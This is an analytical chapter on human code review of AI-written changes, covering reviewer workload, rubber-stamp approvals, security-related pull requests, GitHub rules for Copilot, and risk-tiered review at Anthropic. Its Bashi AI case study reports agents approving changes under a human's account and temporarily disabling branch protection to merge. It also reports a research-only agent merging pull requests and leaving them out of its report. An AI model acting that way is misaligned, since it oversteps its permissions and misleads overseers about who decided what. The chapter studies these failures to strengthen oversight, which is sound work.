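Suppose the photo-sharing service has ten reviewers who can each spend 90 minutes a day on code review, or 900 minutes altogether. If the company produces 60 changes a day, reviewers can give each one 15 minutes. If coding agents raise the number to 180, each gets only 5. With *R* reviewers who have *m* minutes a day each, *n* changes a day and *k* required approvals per change, the average time for one review is

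*t* = *Rm* / (*nk*).

Requiring two approvals for each of the 180 changes would leave two and a half minutes per review. With one approval per change and the original 15 minutes per review, each reviewer would spend four and a half hours a day reading changes. The company could instead let the backlog grow by 120 changes a day.

The average is a little misleading because some changes need almost no time. If 120 of the 180 are trivial and take two minutes each, that leaves 11 minutes for each of the other 60. But somebody has to pick out the trivial ones without reading them closely, and an attacker will try to make a harmful change look trivial.

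AI-written changes may also take longer to review. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 respondents explained why they found these changes harder to approve than human-written ones. About 40% said the AI lacked knowledge of the project, and 27% mentioned the size or number of the changes.

In mid-2025, most public projects were far below this limit. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) classified pull requests that agents opened from May to July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, the median project had one or two such pull requests in that period. Projects with one to five contributors averaged about 50, but a few very heavy users accounted for most of that. Agents have become far more capable since, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the number of changes reviewers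 face now.

### Why approvals become routine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough. Reviewers are especially prone to it when faults are rare. If one AI-written change in 200 has a serious fault, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 199 times out of 200, and the one mistake may go unnoticed for months. A colleague who reads every change carefully will usually find no serious fault and will fall behind.

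A run of good changes is also weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. An agent that gets 5% of its changes wrong has about an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right. It is reasonable for reviewers to relax somewhat after such a run, but it is hard for an observer to tell whether they have good reason to trust the agent or have just stopped paying attention.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of routine approval in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. The study covered 11,429 reviews made between January and July 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Reviewers approved in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews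 requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. In a group of people who reviewed both kinds of change in the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The rate for AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

Yu and colleagues think that habit under a growing workload explains this best, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved, because their developers updated them during the period. The drop in comments fits both explanations, since even a careful reviewer has less to write about when the code is better. The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date and found that experience mattered more, but the two are hard to separate because they rise together for any one reviewer. Reviewers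 may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks, which would improve the code they later approved.

A follow-up study makes carelessness look somewhat less likely. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments by the same reviewers and found no significant decline in how varied, technically specific or actionable they were. However, this analysis misses any reviewers who had started to approve changes without commenting.

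### How many changes a person reviews

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. The pull requests date from December 2024 to the summer of 2025 and come from projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Of these pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, and another 23% were reviewed only by AI systems. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

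These figures depend heavily on which projects are in the dataset. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 projects account for half of the pull requests, and that one of them accounts for 8,913. Duma and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only projects for which they had both AI-written and human-written changes. In those projects, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the remaining projects, the share for AI-written changes works out to about 10%. The low overall figure therefore seems to reflect how some projects work more than a special neglect of AI-written code.

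People's comments depended on whether an AI or a person wrote the change. About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A reviewer could give such an instruction after studying the code or after seeing only that a test failed.

Raida and Hou reported a seemingly very different result. In their 25,264 pull requests, a single developer reviewed and amended the agent's work in 78.9% of cases, according to Help Net Security. Including cases where that one person left the work as it was, the share is 88.7%, and two or more people took part in the other 11.3%. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* counts anyone who helped to review, modify or integrate the agent's work, so a developer who merged a change without comment can presumably count as involved,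 whereas Duma and colleagues would classify the same change as unreviewed.

Human review of AI-written changes has since become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026 for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. The share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, while the share for human-written changes held steady at about 14%. The median time to merge an AI-written change rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours. This trend is compatible with the one Yu and colleagues found, because a project can send more changes to reviewers while its experienced reviewers become more willing to approve them.

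More review has not necessarily meant more independent review. The table shows the average breakdown of a project's merged changes over the whole period. For AI-written changes, "the author" means the developer who gave the agent its task.

| Human participation in the review | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
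| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that independent review is more common for AI-written changes only if the agent counts as the author, because the developer who set the task is then an independent reviewer. If the agent counts as a tool, that developer is checking their own work, and independent review is much less common for AI-written changes.

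For quality, there is a case for counting the developer as a reviewer, because the developer knows what the change should do and did not write the code. Separation of duties requires a second person, and about a quarter of the AI-written changes had one, compared with nearly half of the human-written changes.

Once a review begins, people seem to put more work into AI-written code. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Reviewers may have examined the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have needed more correction. The figure excludes changes that nobody discussed.

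### Whether silence means inattention

In two 2026 studies, most of the AI-written changes that were merged had little or no discussion. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests (22%). *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% of which had neither a visible exchange of feedback nor any commits by a reviewer.

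Reviewers added their own commits in only 7.7% of that sample. This is hard to reconcile with Raida and Hou's finding that one developer reviewed and amended most agents' work. One possible explanation is that Raida and Hou counted some of the agents' own commits as human corrections, since an agent working from a developer's computer can commit under the developer's name.

A reviewer who leaves no comment may still have reviewed the change. They may agree with a one-line correction and have nothing to add, or they may discuss a problem in a chat or a meeting. Some developers probably read an agent's work before the pull request exists. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, the median change by OpenAI's Codex that did not concern security closed about a minute after it opened. That is very little time for a review, but the developer may have just read the same code in another window.

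One silent approval is weak evidence that a reviewer is inattentive, but a long run of them is stronger evidence. As an invented example, suppose careful reviewers comment on half of the changes they approve and careless reviewers comment on 5%. An approval from a careless reviewer is then 1.9 times as likely to be silent as one from a careful reviewer (95% against 50%). If one reviewer in five is careless, a single silent approval raises the probability that the reviewer is careless from 20% to 32%. Five in a row raise it to about 86%.

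The calculation assumes that every change gives a careful reviewer the same chance of finding something to comment on, which is rarely true. Someone who handles only spelling corrections could review diligently and still approve fifty without comment. Comparing people who review similar work is more informative. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one person so that someone else can check them.

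Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies of AI-written changes merged without comments, and neither found that code quality explained the lack of comments. If reviewers mostly stayed silent because they had checked carefully and found nothing wrong, the changes without comments should tend to contain better code. The findings are therefore some evidence against that explanation, although a project's habits and the reviewer's relationship with the author may also determine who comments.

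### Changes that affect security

A routine approval could do the most damage in security, and reviewers do appear to treat security changes differently. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 AI-written pull requests in AIDev that concerned security, such as fixes for vulnerabilities or changes to how users log in, and compared those that had closed with other AI-written changes.

| | Security-related | Other |
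|---|---|---|
| Merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Median time until closed | 3.9 hours | about 7 minutes |
| Average number of comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Much of the difference in merge rates between security-related changes and others comes from size. Security-related changes touched about twice as many files, and most had long descriptions. Reviewers merged about 85% of changes with short or medium descriptions, whether or not they concerned security. Among changes with long descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security-related changes and 60.2% of others. Security-related changes in that group also took longer to close, with a median of 16.5 hours, compared with 5.7 for the others.

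Siddiq and colleagues plausibly interpret the extra time and comments as closer scrutiny. But the time is measured from when a change is opened to when it is closed, so it includes nights, meetings and waiting. Some of the comments may also come from AI reviewers, since Duma and colleagues found that AI systems wrote 72% of review comments on the AI-written changes in this dataset.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, selected 675 security-related pull requests from the same dataset and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change introduced at least one new warning. The most frequent weakness was an inefficient text-matching pattern, which an attacker can exploit by sending text that takes the program extremely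 long to process. Other weaknesses let attackers run commands on the server or reach files outside the intended folder.

Many of these changes were still merged. Rabbi and colleagues' figures for each agent add up to 51 of 354 merged changes with a new warning (14.4%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%). If reviewers had usually rejected changes because of these weaknesses, the rejected group should have had a clearly higher rate of warnings. Rejections often had other causes, such as missing tests or an author who stopped responding.

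Reviewers may take more care over security-related changes and still miss weaknesses in them. In the experiments on security instructions described earlier, more than half of the people told to look for security problems missed the password in the log. Reviewers may also concentrate on the stated purpose of a change. If an agent repairs a login page and adds an inefficient pattern to check usernames, reviewers may discuss only the login and overlook the pattern.

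Rabbi and colleagues could not count any weaknesses that reviewers spotted and authors removed before the merge, because the scan covered only the final code. Some of the remaining warnings may also be false alarms that reviewers rightly ignored. The scan therefore doesn't show what share of weaknesses reviewers catch, but it suggests that a slower and longer discussion doesn't guarantee safe code.

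### What reviewers say and what they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one, and 64.9% said they initially trust its correctness less. When they can't verify part of an AI-written change in time, 43.9% said they block it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Only 5.5% said they would approve the AI-written change and write down the doubt.

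For AI-written changes, 55.2% of respondents said they are most often satisfied by reasoning through all the critical cases themselves, about twice the share for human-written changes. Fewer relied on tests of the risky behaviour. Such reasoning takes more time than a reviewer with 5 minutes per change has.

Some behaviour in public projects fits these answers. Siddiq and colleagues found, without adjusting for size, that reviewers merged 61.5% of AI-written security changes but 79.2% of human-written ones in the same projects. The extra review rounds that Zhong and colleagues found also fit these answers. The rising approval rates in the study by Yu and colleagues fit less well, as do the many changes that nobody reviewed.

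The experiment by Singh and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to testing directly whether developers apply a stricter standard to AI. If they did, those who saw an AI label should have accepted fewer revisions, but the label made no clear difference. In the survey, many reviewers said they would block code they cannot verify, but the developers in the experiment accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

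People may answer surveys honestly and still review less carefully than they report. Questionnaires prompt them to think about a standard, so they probably describe how they review when they are paying attention. At other times, they may approve a change because it looks sensible and the tests have passed. The experiment was artificial in a different way, since the developers would not have to maintain the code they accepted.

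The survey also under-represents the reviewers most relevant here, those who always approve without commenting. Rahman and colleagues invited some participants from AIDev projects, but only developers who had written at least one review comment. Other participants came from a wider set of open-source projects and from LinkedIn. The published results don't compare participants' answers with their own reviews, which would be the most direct way to check whether those who say they are strict really are.

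### What public repositories leave out

The researchers could study only public projects, so none of the repository figures here describes an ordinary company. The photo-sharing service would keep its code in a private repository, where colleagues are paid to review each other's work and an auditor may ask to see the approvals. Those conditions could make review more thorough than in a volunteer project, although deadlines and a much larger number of AI-written changes could make it less thorough.

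Agents are also harder to identify in private repositories. Researchers who study public projects recognise an agent by its account name, its labels or the way it names branches. *Who Approved This?* (2026) concerns a financial technology start-up where agents acted through employees' accounts, so an approval under a person's name might have come from an agent. Anyone who identified agents by account name in such a company would miss much of their work and might count some of it as human review.

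Public records also omit most of what one would like to know about a review, such as how long the reviewer spent reading or what they said in a call. Neither Duma and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues separate projects that require an approval from those that don't. An unreviewed merge is ordinary in a project without that rule, but on a protected branch it would mean somebody had bypassed the safeguard. Their figures therefore describe how people treat AI-written changes in public projects generally, not how well a required approval works.

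A company could learn more from its own records, for example by comparing the number of changes each reviewer handled in a day with the faults that later appeared in them. It would need to adjust for difficulty, since the best reviewers often get the hardest changes. Some companies already use risk to decide which changes need a human reviewer. They most need to know how carefully people read the risky changes, and an average over all changes would hide that.

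## Whether an approval shows that a person decided

A coding agent running on an engineer's computer may be able to use the engineer's GitHub account, so it is not safe to assume that an approval under the engineer's name came from the engineer. Companies usually make that assumption when they study their own review records.

### Five acts behind one approval

Before Sam's change enters main, somebody has to prepare it, read it, decide to accept it, submit the approval and merge it. In a team of human programmers, Sam prepares the change and Omar reads it, decides and clicks "approve", so the approval is a fair sign that Omar did all three. Agents can separate these acts. One agent might write the code and another might read it and report to Omar, who decides based on the report and tells a third agent to approve and merge. Or Omar might have told his agents last week to handle anything routine,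 and might never have heard of this change. GitHub would show the same approval in both cases.

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from public projects that use coding agents. Automated accounts executed 54 of the merges. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the automated account was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person may have set those projects to merge any change that passes the tests, or an agent may have acted alone, and the logs don't show which.

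Chung and Hassan conclude that humans still hold almost all the authority to merge. But they identified agents by account type and name, so they would have counted an agent that merged through a developer's account as a person. They also note that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in their data.

### What happened at Bashi AI

Adam Manji wrote *Who Approved This?* about his company, Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. He is its technical lead and works with two engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had chosen to use approval by someone other than a change's author as evidence that it controlled changes.

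Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account. One session tracked the work and ran the merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

The study covers the 786 pull requests that the company merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. An explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, links 229 of them to agents. Manji inferred that agents were involved in another 428 because they came from his account, where agents opened nearly all the pull requests. Together, the two groups make up 84% of the total.

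To find out who had approved and merged changes, Manji searched about 2,200 saved transcripts of agent sessions for approve and merge commands and matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. He allowed up to ten minutes between command and event for a direct command, and up to four hours for a script that waits for tests. When he checked 30 matches by hand, 29 were right. The transcripts go back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

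From 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests. An agent submitted every one of these approvals, usually with a script that first confirmed that the checks had passed. Agents also made at least 310 of the 317 merges from his account in this phase.

For a pull request that went through Manji's account in this way, the evidence for each of the five acts is uneven.

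| Act | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agent markers and the command that opened the pull request | How much of it an agent wrote |
| Reading it | The agent's own review in the transcript | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | None | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub's record and the transcript | Nothing |
| Executing the merge | GitHub's record and the transcript | Who gave the instruction |

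The company enforced the rule continuously from 3 October, and by the end of the study it had merged 263 pull requests into main, excluding automatic dependency updates. All 263 had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's marker, so agents had worked on both the change and its approval, while GitHub showed two people as author and approver.

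Manji made some of the decisions behind his account's approvals himself and had an agent pass them on. He left others to agents that he had told to review the code critically. He kept no record of which decisions were his, so the number of changes that no person decided on could be anywhere from 0 to 71.

A person may not have read the changes in the other 192 merges either. Those merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer told him that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review before the engineer checked their findings and decided. The two engineers gave ratings of 3 and 4 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line. An engineer who checks an agent's findings has made a decision, but may not notice what the agent missed.

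### Checking the evidence for each merge

Manji also tested whether each merge had the evidence that the company's rule required. GitHub enforces such a rule on a protected branch, but only while it is switched on, so he worked out the answer again from GitHub's records. His check has three steps:

1. Take the last commit in the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that commit, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. It counts only if it is that reviewer's latest verdict and nobody has dismissed it.
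3. Find the latest run of the required test on the same commit that started before the merge. It must also have finished successfully before the merge.

A merge passes if it has both the approval and the test result. Suppose Omar approves Sam's change at 10:00, and Sam pushes a correction at 10:20. The tests on the new version run from 10:22 to 10:30 and succeed.

| What happens next | Result of the check |
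|---|---|
| Sam merges at 10:40 | Fails, because Omar's approval is stale |
| Omar approves the new version at 10:24 and Sam merges at 10:26 | Fails, because the tests are still running |
| Omar approves the new version at 10:35 and Sam merges at 10:40 | Passes |
| An agent approves the new version through Omar's account at 10:35 and Sam merges at 10:40 | Passes |

The check can find a missing or stale approval, but it cannot distinguish the last two cases because GitHub records them identically.

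*Who Approved This?* divides the results for Bashi AI into three periods, again without the dependency updates.

| Period and destination | Merges | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

During the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did. The 18 failures in the transition period matter more because the team was by then supposed to be following the rule. In most of these cases, an agent switched off enforcement just long enough to merge. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, scripts repeatedly lifted the rule for administrators before a merge and restored it afterwards, under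 a recorded emergency procedure for a security problem. Fourteen of the 18 merges received an approval later, and four never did.

On 1 October, with enforcement off, the only remaining check on the tests was a faulty script. It read a summary status instead of the result of the required test on the latest commit. The script recorded four merges as having passed, although the test had failed in three of them and had not started in the fourth.

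The six failures in the enforced period happened on branches that the rule did not cover. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below, with only the lowest set to merge into main. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. On 14 October an agent merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, starting at the top and merging each into the branch below. Each merge changed the pull request beneath it, so six of the seven merges relied on approvals of an earlier version. Tests on the new versions began some minutes later.

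The company's rule allowed this, and the combined change of 1,325 lines received the fresh approval and passing test it still needed to enter main. However, an auditor who reads the history will see seven merges by the technical lead, although an agent planned and carried them out. The auditor also can't tell whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its parts.

The study describes one company with three engineers, where the rule had been fully in force for only two weeks. Manji studied his own team, chose which incidents to record, manages the two people he surveyed, and had Claude's help with the analysis and writing. The transcripts and code are private, so outsiders can't repeat the work, and no auditor has assessed it. The findings are unflattering to him, though, which makes them easier to believe. The 27% may be quite untypical of other companies, but a single well-documented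 case is enough to show that a required approval can work exactly as designed while nobody can say who made the decisions.

### GitHub's rules for its own agents

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, avoids some of this confusion by working under its own name. If Sam asks Copilot to raise the upload limit, the pull request belongs to Copilot. GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval, so Sam can't approve the change alone.

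The rule would not have helped at Bashi AI, where agents were acting for the approver, because it covers who asked for the code, not whether an agent is using Omar's account to approve it.

Since September 2026 an administrator has also been able to let Copilot's review count as a required approval. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but GitHub does not count that assessment as an approval unless an administrator has allowed it. An enterprise can keep the feature off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, and an organisation can leave it to each repository. A repository's administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. At the photo-sharing service, Lena could let it approve changes to the help pages but not to the billing code. The feature is still in public preview.

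GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval of a change when the author pushes a new commit. Copilot reviews the new version only if somebody requests another review or the project has set it to review every push, according to GitHub's current guide to Copilot code review. A review usually takes less than 30 seconds. If the project requires one approval and has no other rule, a developer could therefore write a change and merge it a minute later without anyone else seeing it.

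The record would at least be accurate, because Copilot's name is on the approval and nobody reading it later would think that Omar had agreed. The administrator made the human decision by choosing to let Copilot approve files of that kind, and is a better person to ask about a bad merge than a colleague who never saw it.

Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, not from main. GitHub's guide explains that this lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an author change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. An author cannot change the required human owners this way, because GitHub reads the code-owners file from the receiving branch. A team that counts Copilot's approvals should therefore require a person to approve any change to the instruction files. The photo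 service's example file already lists Lena as the owner of the usual ones.

GitHub's rule on work requested from Copilot requires "another reviewer" but does not specify a person, so Copilot's own approval may satisfy it. A team that uses Copilot both to write and to approve code should test whether it does.

### Keeping a human decision on record

If agents had their own accounts, GitHub's record would show which actions were theirs. *Who Approved This?* points out that this is not enough. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so an agent's approval could still count. Manji proposes listing only people in the code-owners file and requiring a code owner's approval. An agent could then still comment or approve, but its approval would not satisfy the rule.

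However, separate accounts for agents can let one person both request a change and approve it. Of the 263 merges into main in the enforced period, 185 were pull requests from Manji's account that an engineer had approved. If his agents had opened them under their own names, Manji would not have been the author and could have approved them alone. GitHub's rule on requested work prevents this for Copilot, but a team using other agents would need its own rule. It could require two human approvals for agents' changes, as SLSA recommends for changes made by robots in general.

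Even a file that lists only people can't ensure that a person approved a change if agents can log in as those people. Every owner in the photo service's file is a person, but an agent with access to Omar's account could approve as Omar. The company would have to keep approval credentials away from agents, perhaps by having Omar approve only from a device that no agent can use.

Agents should not be able to change the protection settings either. Agents made every settings change that Manji found in the transcripts, using the same credentials that let them approve pull requests. Telling agents to leave the settings alone is less reliable than removing their access. In August, an agent that Manji had assigned to research and told to take no action merged two pull requests. The agent's report did not mention the merges, and Manji learned of them from a routine query. The company later wrote 45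 standing corrections for its agents, of which 35 existed only as instructions and three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism. Taking administrator rights away from agents seems the least disruptive of these remedies, since a team should rarely need to change the settings.

A record of the decision itself is harder to secure. An agent could add a note to each approval naming its session and stating that Manji had agreed. The note would help somebody find the transcript, but the agent could write it even if it were false. Manji concludes that such a record is good evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use, and the simplest such channel is the person's own approval from an account that no agent holds.

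A team has to agree on what an approval means. One Bashi AI engineer used approval to mean that the agents' findings were sound and the change was acceptable, not that a person had read every line. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure before merging. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes instead, because GitHub does not enforce conditions written in the text of an approval.

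These remedies take reviewers' time, but perhaps not much at this scale. The 71 approvals fell within two weeks, about five a day. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken Manji about an hour and a quarter a day, and the two engineers could have reviewed some of each other's changes.

Most of the remedies remain untested at Bashi AI. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account. He planned to give them their own identity before the audit and to disclose the earlier approvals, since 43 of the 71 merges had already reached the running product. He mentions one other project that found the same problem and moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026.

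### Whether a signature secures accountability

A defender of required approval might accept all this and still value the signature, because it gives Omar a reason to take care and lets the company know who is accountable for a failure.

The first half of this argument has some support. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The engineers mentioned their own standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. The researchers then had four groups of five or six people act out code reviews, and found that participants came to share responsibility once colleagues were involved. One participant said of approving somebody's change, "I'm also on the line".

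Each group also discussed a review of the same code by ChatGPT. Participants widely praised the review's quality, but several said that nobody can hold a model accountable. One said they might have ignored its suggestions unless the issue was very big. Another said that the code's author would be the only person responsible if a model did the review. That might make some authors more careful, but a participant in a different group expected less accountability because neither reputation nor pride was at stake.

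Alami and colleagues studied what people said they felt during staged reviews in early 2024. They did not test whether people who feel accountable find more faults. Their participants cared about a colleague's opinion of them, and a stored approval does not guarantee that a colleague was involved. An engineer at Bashi AI who received an approval under Manji's name might have thought that Manji was now accountable for the change too, though Manji might not have known about it.

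The second half of the argument is that somebody will answer for a failure, but that person may not have been able to prevent it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who gets the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

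One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The public still quickly turned its attention to the safety driver, who may have been looking at a screen. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers similarly blamed the operators, though the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, which the operators needed to know.

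A reviewer with 180 agent-written changes in the team's queue and five minutes for each is in a similar position. If one of the changes deletes customers' photos, the company can point to the reviewer's approval, and nobody has to ask who decided to triple the number of changes without adding reviewers.

Elish herself describes a case that limits the comparison. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians who operated it largely escaped blame. They could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Operators therefore do not always take the blame, and a good investigation makes it less likely that they will.

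A reviewer also has more control than a safety driver, because a pull request waits if the reviewer does nothing, while a car keeps moving if the driver does nothing. If Omar has time to read a change and is free to refuse it, but approves it unread, it is fair to blame him. Whether he is free to refuse depends on what happens to reviewers who let the queue grow.

At Bashi AI, Manji would not be a moral crumple zone for his agents' approvals, because he set up the arrangement and held the administrator's rights. The two engineers are closer to being moral crumple zones, because their manager's agents produced most of the changes that reached main, and the engineers' names are on the approvals.

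In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He concluded from research on how people use such systems that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, since they defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. Requiring oversight then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and moves responsibility from the officials who chose it to the staff who operate it.

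Some of Green's evidence applies poorly to code review. A reviewer can run a program before approving it, but a judge can't test a prediction about a defendant before acting on it. Mistaken refusals also do less harm in code review, because wrongly rejecting a change usually just delays it, whereas a judge who wrongly overrules an algorithm may keep somebody in jail. The delay can still be serious if the change is a security fix.

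Reviewers may also respond better to instructions than Green's account suggests. He cites research in which people kept deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify them. An instruction to look for security problems made a large difference in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, but it pointed reviewers to one kind of flaw and did not have to overcome their trust in an agent.

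Lawmakers have partly taken up the criticism. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). But a coding agent at a photo-sharing service would probably not count as high-risk, and mentioning the bias in a law does not give an overseer more time or better evidence.

Green wants agencies to write a justification for using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. He does not propose removing people from decisions. A company has no public to ask, but it could require the same justification from whoever decides to let agents write its code. That manager would have to show that reviewers catch faults at the expected workload, and would share the blame if the reviewers failed to.

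Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsing a change from being accountable for it. They observe that a team may be accountable for code that automatic rules merged into main without anyone's clear approval. If the photo service lets Copilot approve changes to its help pages, the company is still responsible for the information customers get from them. Recording Omar's approval of those changes would help only if he read them.

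## Which changes get a human reviewer and what checks the rest

When human reviewers don't have time to read every change, companies that rely heavily on coding agents increasingly assign reviews by risk. They send the most dangerous changes to a person and leave many of the others to AI reviewers and automated checks.

### What Anthropic's engineers still review

At Anthropic, agents produce more code than the engineers could read. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may describe the busiest day. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes a company chart with about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. At 15 minutes each, reading 17,000 changes would take 4,250 hours a day.

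Seven engineers built a new version control system, Scion, to cope with this volume. They still review every change to Scion, but they check what it is meant to do instead of reading every line, according to a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*. This kind of review can stop a change that nobody should have asked for. The engineers often had to tell Claude "no" because it had broken a basic constraint of the design or added unnecessary complexity. Reviewing a change's purpose is less likely to catch code that does something its description leaves out, because finding that usually means reading or running the code.

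Anthropic also now concentrates on automated tests between merge and deployment, because thousands of changes merge in parallel, too many for a single queue, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, a Japanese summary of the company's account. A faulty change can then enter main without reaching users, as long as nothing is deployed before the tests finish. A company that copies this arrangement has to protect the step before deployment as carefully as it once protected main. Main still needs some protection, because developers' computers and test servers run code from it.

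Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has its own repository and rules, and Claude writes about 90% of the code there. Wang (2026) argues in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in incidents or reverts (merged changes that someone later has to undo).

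Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the first agent's work. Then the required tests run, several agents review the change for bugs, and a separate review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. An AI classifier also assigns the change a risk level, which determines how many people must approve it. The levels below come from @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a summary of the team's post.

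| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can send a change to a human reviewer even when its risk level doesn't require one, and changes to some paths always need a person. Two members of the team described how they arrived at this system in a July interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). At first people reviewed everything. The team then removed human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching every issue there. Code owners still review every change to the most critical parts by hand. Judging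 the AI reviewer this way can't account for flaws that both it and the people missed.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean fewer bad merges, because twice as many merges at 60% of the old revert rate would produce 1.2 times as many reverts. The revert rate also excludes vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed. Anthropic released several new models in those months, so the code may have improved before any reviewer saw it.

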